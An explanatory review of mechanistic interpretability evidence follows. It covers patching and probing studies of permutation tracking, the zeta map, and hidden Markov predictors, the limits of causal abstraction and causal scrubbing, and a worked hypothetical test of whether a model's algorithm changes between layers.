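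- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four. It is the doubling scheme for a running sum, with permutations in place of numbers.
- The parity-associative algorithm computes parity in a few early layers, and finds the rest of the answer by the associative method.

To tell these apart, they used prefix patching. The donor and receiving runs had the same list except for the first permutation. After a chosen layer, they copied the residual stream from the donor run into the receiving run, at every position from the start of the list up to a chosen point, and checked whether this restored the donor's answer. The shortest prefix that restores it shows how far the first permutation's influence has travelled toward the last position.

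The table gives this length for a list of eight permutations. For simplicity, the parallel algorithm in the table finishes in one layer, although a real one would need a few.

| After layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the associative column, for example, position 2 holds the product of the first two permutations after layer 1. Restoring position 1 alone no longer helps, because position 2 has already attended to it. Position 4 then takes in position 2's contents in layer 2, and position 8 takes in position 4's in layer 3.

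We can use the same numbers to work out at how many positions a probe should be able to decode the current order. The probe's accuracy should therefore rise steadily with depth for the sequential algorithm, jump for the parallel one, and double with each layer for the associative one.

Under the parity-associative algorithm, patching results should depend on whether the donor and receiving lists have the same parity. If they do, the results should resemble those of the associative algorithm. If their parities differ, the last position will already hold the receiving run's parity after the first few layers. Restoring a prefix can then bring back the rest of the donor's answer but not its parity, unless the prefix includes the last position. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the results should show a middle region where patching restores about half of the effect. A probe for parity should reach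 full accuracy early, well before a probe for the complete order.

### Two kinds of trained model

Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 permutations for three objects and for five, using 90% for training and the rest for analysis. They mostly fine-tuned the 12-layer Pythia-160M to give the objects' order after every permutation. They also trained other Pythia and GPT-2 models, some from pre-trained weights and some from random weights.

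Patching and probing both matched the associative algorithm's predictions in some models and the parity-associative algorithm's predictions in the rest. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could match different algorithms.

Separating the pairs by parity gave the most specific evidence. When the donor and receiving lists had the same parity, both clusters showed the associative curve. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed that curve, but the parity-associative models showed one roughly like the parallel curve. Patching the middle region of the parity-associative models produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

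Probes could decode parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative models. With three objects, the vectors in the parity-associative models formed a triangular prism, with even orderings on one triangular face and odd on the other.

The clusters also differed on longer lists. Li and colleagues measured the list length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer lists than the complete order did. In associative models, both fell below 98% at the same length, and these models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than parity-associative models did.

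A 12-layer model that applied one permutation per layer could get no further than the 13th order in the list, so success on lists of 100 is enough to rule out the simple sequential algorithm. The parallel algorithm was a plausible alternative mainly on the task with three objects. On that task, the results distinguish it from the associative algorithm, which needs about seven layers for a list of 100.

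Li and colleagues describe their predictions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for each algorithm. For instance, a network that sometimes combined three neighbours instead of two might produce nearly the same curves. Li makes a stronger claim in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, saying the results "tell us that transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The paper supports the narrower claim that these models behave like one of two idealised algorithms and unlike the other two.

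### What the attention maps added

A model that computes parity separately needs to find only the odd permutations. Li and colleagues found heads that do this and called them parity heads. They scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it put significantly more weight on odd permutations than on even ones. The table gives the three highest scores in each kind of model.

| Task | Parity-associative models | Associative models |
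|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% |
| Five objects | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% |

The high-scoring heads were in the first two layers for three objects and in the third and fourth for five. This large difference appears where the parity-associative algorithm predicts it. However, Li and colleagues don't report removing these heads, so the evidence that the model computes parity early comes from patching and probing, and the heads plausibly explain how it does so.

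In associative models, attention became sparser in later layers and formed a tree, with each layer linking positions further apart. This evidence is less firm. Li and colleagues plotted three lists, showing only connections that had a weight above 0.95 and ranked among the top few at both ends. The trees contained redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because several trees overlap, and Li and colleagues did not score how tree-like the patterns were.

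If the associative account is right, the tree shows a trained model using the doubling scheme, so this attention shift doesn't mean the algorithm has changed. Attention in parity-associative models shifts more strikingly, from odd permutations in early layers to widely spaced positions in later ones. But parity and the rest of the answer are two parts of one result, so these models don't switch algorithms during the run either. Li and colleagues established a difference in algorithm only between separately trained models.

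Li and colleagues could also influence which kind of model they got. Training first on parity alone produced parity-associative models, even from pre-trained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to become associative. Training models from random weights to predict the next token in lists with uneven, topic-like statistics always produced associative models, while training on random lists had no effect. For these comparisons, they classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps and did not repeat the patching and probing.

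### Do other models track state in the same way?

Later work suggests that transformers often stop at something like parity. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers on many kinds of reversible operation, including permutations. Beyond the first few items in a list, the models usually identified a class of possible answers and spread their predictions almost evenly within it. When the task used all permutations of four objects, the class was the 12 orders with the correct parity.

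If a model knows the class and nothing more, its accuracy within the correct class should be one divided by the number of members. This prediction needs no fitting, and it was very close:

| Permutations used | Orders left in the class | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects, all | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| Four objects, even only | 4 | 25.00% | 25.00–25.02% |
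| Four objects, all | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| Five objects, all | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

Zhang and Li prove that, for lists of three or more permutations, these classes contain exactly the information that remains when the order of the list is ignored. Consistent with this, shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed the models' predictions. Parity is therefore one example of a more general shortcut. Another example, for the even permutations of four objects, has three classes instead of two.

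Longer training didn't necessarily lead to the full algorithm. After five million updates, one model trained on four objects was still reliable only for the first nine permutations. But Zhang and Li's two standard designs have only three and four layers. An associative algorithm that doubled the number of permutations it combined in each layer would cover at most 16 in four layers, far fewer than it could in the 12-layer Pythia. The two studies are compatible if order-free information is easy to learn and the associative part needs more depth or a better starting point.

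Training also matters. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct order after every permutation. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues instead wrote permutations as program traces, in which print statements reveal the state, and trained models to predict the next token. Transformers failed at this version, while some recurrent networks did well.

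The strongest challenge to generalising from permutations comes from a study using ordinary language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pre-trained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. They reasoned that if a model updates the whole scene as it reads, a probe at the end should be able to locate every object, but if it gathers information only when asked, the probe should succeed only for the box in the question.

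In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the whole scene stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for the box in question reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model worked through changes to that box layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found that they weren't. The model seemed to collect the relevant objects in parallel at the last position.

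A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, so the low scores don't prove that the model never tracks the whole scene. But they also don't support the idea that language models generally use an associative scan. Tang and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because their instructions name each object directly, which lets a model retrieve names without computing every intermediate state. Li and colleagues left open whether their algorithms apply to ordinary language.

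Sometimes a suggestive pattern appears only in a transformer's attention matrix. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks that track whether a stream of bits contains an odd number of ones. In recurrent networks, internal states split apart during training and then merged. A transformer showed a similar pattern in its attention matrix but not in its hidden vectors. The paper leaves open how such mergers could produce an algorithm in a transformer, and the attention matrix alone isn't enough to determine this.

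### From an attention map to a theorem

Researchers studying permutations started with candidate algorithms, while those studying the zeta map started with attention patterns and used them to find an algorithm that nobody had written down.

The zeta map turns one correctly nested string of brackets into another of the same length, and each string comes from exactly one input. Mathematicians use it to show that two formulas for a family of polynomials agree. They already knew several ways to compute it. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025), in *From Black Box to Bijection*, trained a transformer on all 742,900 strings with 13 pairs of brackets. The model had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one bracket at a time. Each had one layer with one attention head.

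Huang and colleagues looked at the decoder's attention to the input. To describe it, they used the nesting depth just after each bracket, which they call its level. They saw three patterns:

1. For the first output bracket, the decoder attended to input positions with the highest level.
2. It consistently ignored opening brackets.
3. As it wrote more of the output, its attention often moved from one closing bracket to the next, where the level is one lower.

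From these patterns they devised the scaffolding map, which writes out brackets one level at a time, from the highest level down and from right to left within each level. It starts at the peaks, which are opening brackets immediately followed by a closing one. After a peak's level has been written out, one walker moves right from the peak along closing brackets and another moves left along opening brackets. Each walker drops one level per step and stops when it runs out of brackets of its own kind. At each level, the map writes the brackets at that level's peaks and those the walkers have reached.

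For "(()())", it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The peaks are positions 2 and 4. Level 2 gives positions 4 and 2, which are "((". Level 1 gives positions 5, 3 and 1, which are "))(". Level 0 gives position 6, which is ")". Joining these in order gives the output "(())()".

Huang and colleagues tested two parts of this account on the model. Removing the decoder's attention to opening brackets lowered accuracy by only 1.5%, so the decoder relied little on attending to them directly. A follow-up, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2026), reports that a linear probe decoded levels from the encoder with 84% accuracy.

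This result, like those from other probes for nesting depth, is weak evidence by itself. The ablation is stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. The 2026 paper rejects the idea that the encoder copies information about opening brackets into the vectors at closing brackets. Blocking the decoder's attention can't rule out such copying, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. The level at a closing bracket depends on how many opening brackets came before it, so if the encoder computes levels at all, it must have moved some information about those opening brackets.

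The follow-up also proves that the scaffolding map gives the same result as the zeta map on strings of every length, apart from a convention about reading direction. The proof compares the new procedure with a known one level by level and doesn't involve the network, so it would be valid even if the network worked in some other way.

The attention patterns therefore led to a correct algorithm for the task, but this does not show that the model uses it. The model may match the algorithm only loosely, since half of the walkers in the scaffolding map move along opening brackets, which the decoder ignores. Huang and colleagues say the model implements a "fuzzy" version of the procedure, and they found signs that models trained from different random starting points solve the task in different ways.

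### Comparing a model with an optimal predictor

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a more exact standard to compare a model with. They studied sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols. For example, the weather might change from day to day while an observer sees only whether people carry umbrellas. The task is to predict the next symbol.

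One way to predict the next symbol in a sequence is to keep a running estimate of the hidden state. Another is to predict directly from a fixed window of recent symbols. Dai and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences generated by a single model with three hidden states and three symbols. The transformer attended mainly to a few recent symbols, as we would expect if it used the window method.

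They then tested the window account without using the attention weights. Let *x* be the network's vector after attention, and *W* the matrix that turns it into a prediction. A probe *R* decodes the last eight symbols from *x*, and $W_{\text{th}}$ is the best linear predictor from those eight symbols. If the network uses a window, then

$$W \approx W_{\text{th}}R$$

The difference between the two sides was close to zero. Both gave poor predictions before attention, but afterwards they were about as accurate as the theoretical predictor applied to the symbols themselves. The match improved as the window grew to about six symbols, then levelled off.

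This is a demanding numerical test, but its two sides aren't fully independent, because Dai and colleagues fitted *R* to the network's own vectors. If the recent symbols are easy to decode and both sides predict well, the matrices must be somewhat similar. The result is strong evidence that attention gathers recent symbols in a form a linear predictor can use. Blocking attention to everything outside the window would directly test whether the network needs older symbols.

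In all three cases, the researchers could check their interpretation against something other than the attention map. Li and colleagues had predictions for patching and probing, Huang and colleagues knew their function's correct output for every input, and Dai and colleagues had an optimal predictor. Comparing rival algorithms also helped, because an attention pattern is more informative when at least one plausible algorithm predicts a different pattern. Huang and colleagues relied less on such comparisons, but seeing that the decoder attended little to opening brackets did lead them away from a known procedure that reads both kinds of bracket.

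Larger models are harder to match to one algorithm. Dai and colleagues compared 12 pre-trained language models with several standard predictors on 75 hidden Markov models, and no single method matched the language models in every setting. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could decode statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols in two contrasting settings. Patching those statistics changed the predictions effectively only in the setting where the latest symbol nearly identified the hidden state. In the other setting, where the model had to combine evidence from a longer stretch of symbols, the patch had almost no effect, and patching the prediction from a window of four symbols worked better. This supports the claim that the model relies on different quantities for different kinds of sequence, but it provides little evidence about whether the algorithm switches between layers.

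## What evidence would establish that the algorithm changed?

To establish that the algorithm changed between layers, researchers would have to identify what the early layers compute, identify what different quantities the later layers compute, and show that the later layers don't build on the earlier result. Two general methods, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, test whether a network computes a proposed set of quantities. Wrong explanations can pass both tests, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how researchers set them up.

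### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, researchers match each quantity in a proposed algorithm to a part of the network. They then change one quantity in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

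One example is a small hand-built network that receives each item as 0 or 1. Two of its units compute $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2-x_1)$. Both are zero if the first pair of items matches, and one is positive if it doesn't, so together they correspond to the result of checking that pair. Two similar units correspond to the result of checking the second pair.

Suppose the receiving run gets the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the donor run gets (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each run has one matching pair, so both answers are "no". If we copy the donor's result for the first pair into the receiving run of the algorithm, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes "yes". Copying the two corresponding units in the network also changes its answer to "yes". Since neither run produces "yes" by itself, this is good evidence that the units carry the result of the first check.

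This method, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the outcome. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that work on large models usually aims for an approximate match.

Trained networks rarely store a quantity in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the two-pair task, no group of units matched the algorithm directly, but a match appeared after they rotated the vectors in a hidden layer. Researchers usually find such a rotation by training it until the swaps give the predicted answers, a method called distributed alignment search. If the search fails, the network may still implement the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*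 points out that testing the wrong match can miss an algorithm that is present.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a hypothesis about how a network works. Researchers replace everything that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right, then check whether the network still performs as well.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and must say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and a later component combines the results. A further component, C, is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 0, 7), the hypothesis allows three replacements at once:

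- A's output can come from (8, 2, 1), because 8 is also greater than 3.
- B's output can come from (1, 3, 9), because 3, like 0, is not greater than 3.
- C's output can come from any input.

The answer should still be "yes". If the hypothesis had wrongly treated B as irrelevant, B's output could also come from any input. For (1, 0, 7), B's output might come from (1, 8, 2), which would change the answer from "no" to "yes" and lower the network's performance.

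Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with shuffled labels, two partial accounts scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed account that combined them scored 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple account much like the "Maria Lopez" example scored only 35%, so it left out much of what that model did. The score rose to 86% when the account allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and included some other additions.

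Causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. For example, if every first number greater than 3 is also even, component A might be checking for either property. Causal scrubbing can also overrate an explanation that ignores a component that normally suppresses a heuristic. One of the researchers later said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research.

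### Several explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

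The network had two hidden layers of three units, so Méloux and colleagues could examine every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where interchange interventions worked perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't rule out another.

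The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

These results depend on treating a perfect score as the only standard for an explanation. That standard is easy to meet for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. An explanation of two-digit addition has to fit thousands of inputs. But the problem also seems to occur outside toy tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pre-trained language models from three families and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

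Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. But tests can't establish that the algorithm changed if an explanation without a change also passes them.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The choice of mapping creates a more basic problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof needs five assumptions:

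- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer.
- Every possible answer can be reached from every layer by some choice of vector.
- The network is large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's quantities.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input has its own vector, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and return a vector that produces that answer. The mapping then does the calculation that researchers meant to find in the network.

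In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit for the two-pair task computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. Instead, it computes the final answer from all four items in a single step. A permissive mapping can still recover whether the second pair matches by comparing the final answer with the unused result. When researchers change the first result, the mapping also changes the final answer to fit, so the circuit appears to follow the three-step algorithm even though it never compares the two pairs.

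The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues could often find one by training. In a small network with random weights, swaps for the two-pair task gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time. In Pythia language models with random weights, swaps almost always gave the predicted answer on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The researchers also matched an algorithm to two small trained models that can't do this task.

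Linear mappings were more informative. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's accuracy. A flexible mapping trained on one set of names also failed on new names, so it had not captured a general procedure.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't make causal abstraction useless. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. For instance, if a child compares pairs of faces by the three-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite work in which quantities found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

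### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes the guarantee that everything will match, but false matches can still occur. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a false match in Llama-3.1-8B, found while testing whether the model carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry because the ones digits add up to 11, while 18 + 11 = 29 has none. If a swap replaces only the first problem's carry value with the second's, which is zero, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

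Rotations alone did not reliably produce this result. A slightly more flexible linear mapping, which could also stretch and skew two dimensions, worked well. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% normally and about 99.1% after they deleted two random ones.

They conclude that the mapping had joined two unrelated directions. One separated problems with a carry from problems without one, and moving the vector along the other changed the answer by ten. The model did not seem to use the first direction to control the second. They call such a combination a parasite feature and treat Makelov and colleagues' subspace-patching illusion as a special case of it. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the deletion, so the deletion result is strong evidence but not proof.

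They also looked at where ordinary inputs fell in the two dimensions. For a real feature (whether a subject is singular or plural), sentences fell in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the carry, both kinds of problem fell in the middle, where the answer didn't change, so ordinary runs never reached the regions that the swaps relied on.

These results suggest several requirements for a meaningful test. Researchers should choose the class of mappings before they see the results, and fit the same mappings to an untrained network to see how much the fitting can achieve alone. They should test the mapping on inputs not used to fit it. They should check that deleting the quantity harms the model's performance, and that the values used in a swap also occur in ordinary runs. They should also run the same tests on the most plausible rival algorithms.

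### An invented claim

Suppose a researcher gives a 24-layer language model the prompt "A: 27+64= B: 35+18= A:", and the model answers 91. From the last position, most attention goes to 27 and 64 in layers 1 to 12, and to the equals sign after 64 in layers 13 to 24. The researcher claims this shift means that the model switches from retrieval to calculation.

To test the claim that the model switches from retrieval to calculation, we first need to define "retrieval". If it means collecting the two numbers, the claim is wrong, because collecting and adding are steps of one algorithm. For a switch to occur, retrieval has to mean something like recalling the answer to a similar problem. Suppose the model has memorised 25 + 65 = 90 and recalls 90 when given 27 + 64. The claim is then that the early layers recall 90, and the later layers discard it and calculate 91 from the digits.

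At least three other explanations would produce the same attention plot:

- **One procedure:** the last position adds the tens digits in the early layers (20 + 60 = 80). The equals sign holds the sum of the ones digits (7 + 4 = 11), which the last position reads later and adds to get 91.
- **Sink:** the last position collects both numbers early and adds them itself. The equals sign is an attention sink, so attending to it later moves almost no information.
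- **Gathered earlier:** the equals sign reads both numbers in the early layers and adds them. The last position copies 91 from there and doesn't need what it read from 27 and 64.

If the algorithm really changed, the equals sign would hold the digits of both numbers, and the last position would use them in the later layers to calculate the answer.

### What each explanation predicts

The prompt contains a second problem so that pattern patching can be informative. The donor prompt for pattern patching is the same except that it ends in "B:". Copying the attention patterns from the donor run's later layers makes the last position attend to the equals sign after 35+18 instead of the one after 27+64. For value patching, the donor prompt replaces problem A with 46+29, and only the later layers' value vectors at A's equals sign come from that run.

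| Test | One procedure | Sink | Gathered earlier | Real switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late attention to "=", weighted by the length of the value vectors | Large | Small | Large | Large |
| Blocking early attention to 27 and 64 | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | 91 | 91 |
| Blocking late attention to "=" | Wrong answer | 91 | Wrong answer | 90 |
| Pattern patching in late layers | 93 | 91 | 53 | 53 |
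| Value patching in late layers | 95 | 91 | 75 | 75 |
| What a probe finds after layer 12 | 80 at the last position | 27 and 64 at the last position | 91 at "=" | 90 at the last position, and the digits at "=" |

Adding the tens of problem A to the ones of problem B gives 93 (80 + 13), and adding the same tens to the ones of 46 + 29 gives 95 (80 + 15). No ordinary run produces either number, so these results would be strong evidence for one combined procedure.

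Only late blocking and the probes can distinguish a real switch from information gathered earlier. Either way, the last position depends on the equals sign and does not need to attend to the numbers itself in early layers. A study that stopped at the attention patches could therefore produce strong results without establishing whether the model had switched.

Some predictions depend on how the test works. If the equals sign is a sink, blocking it could itself damage the answer, so setting its value vectors to zero would be safer. A sink that contributes the same vector in every problem would look large in the first row, but value patching would still give 91.

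### Testing whether the later layers drop the early result

If the results fit a real switch, causal abstraction can test the part that matters most. Researchers would look for the recalled answer in the last position's vector after layer 12, and replace it with the one from a donor problem, such as 38 + 21, for which the model might recall 60. This leads to two predictions:

1. In an otherwise ordinary run, the answer stays at 91, because the later layers don't use the recalled answer.
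2. With late attention to the equals sign blocked, the answer changes from 90 to 60, because the recalled answer is all that's left.

The second result is needed to interpret the first. Without evidence that the replacement could affect the output, an answer that stayed at 91 might only mean that the researchers had changed the wrong part of the vector.

They would also have to show that the later layers calculate. For example, replacing the carry with the value from a problem that has no carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and deleting the carry should make the model fail on problems that need it. The match that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B passed the first test but failed the second.

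In terms of the quantities the researchers specified in advance, the later calculation starts again from the digits, as claimed. This remains true even if someone describes the model as running a single algorithm that discards its first attempt.

### Controls

Each positive result needs a comparison that ought to fail:

- For wrong layers, researchers block or patch the same number of layers elsewhere in the network. If this has the same effect, layers 13 to 24 have no special role.
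- For unrelated donors, they copy patterns and values from prompts of the same length that contain no addition. These may damage the answer but shouldn't produce 53 or 75.
- For comparison heads, they patch other heads in the same layers, including some that attend to the equals sign just as strongly. They should choose the important heads on one set of problems and test them on another.
- For new prompts, they use numbers and wordings that played no part in fitting the probes or mappings.
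- For new training seeds, they repeat the tests on models trained from other random starting points, which may have learned a different algorithm. If only one model exists, the claim should cover only that model.

Testing on new prompts matters because a proposed algorithm that matches the model on every tested input can still fail on the next one. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example of two models that agree on the first *n* inputs, but the proposed algorithm fits only one of them once input *n* + 1 is included. Problems that the model answers confidently are also better test cases, since alternative explanations seem to be less common for them.

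*Position* (2026) lists assumptions behind activation patching, and two matter here. The patch must not activate a dormant pathway, and the measure must reflect the property under study. Researchers should therefore count how often the model gives the exact number predicted, not just how often it stops giving 91.

### Which results would settle it

An answer of 93 or 95 after the patches would refute the claim, because the later layers would be combining what they read with the early result. The claim would also be wrong if the later value vectors made no difference, or if the equals sign already held 91 and the last position copied it. Any systematic effect of the recalled answer in an ordinary run would refute it too. For example, if replacing 90 with 60 changed the answer to 61, the later layers would be adding one to the recalled answer, so recalling and correcting would be steps of the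 same procedure.

Other outcomes would leave the question open. Blocking might produce scattered wrong answers instead of 90, which wouldn't show what the model uses the route for. The patches might give none of the predicted numbers, perhaps because the model adds in a way that isn't on the list of rivals. A probe might find 90 after layer 12 without any sign that the model can use it, as with the quotients that Darade and Thorat decoded in their base-conversion networks.

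The hardest case to interpret would be a model that gave 90 when researchers blocked the equals sign, although no probe could find 90 after layer 12 in an ordinary run. The later layers might recall the answer only because the block had removed what they normally use. Retrieval would then be a backup for when calculation fails, and the experiment itself would have caused the switch. But the probe might have missed the 90, so this result would neither establish nor refute the claim.
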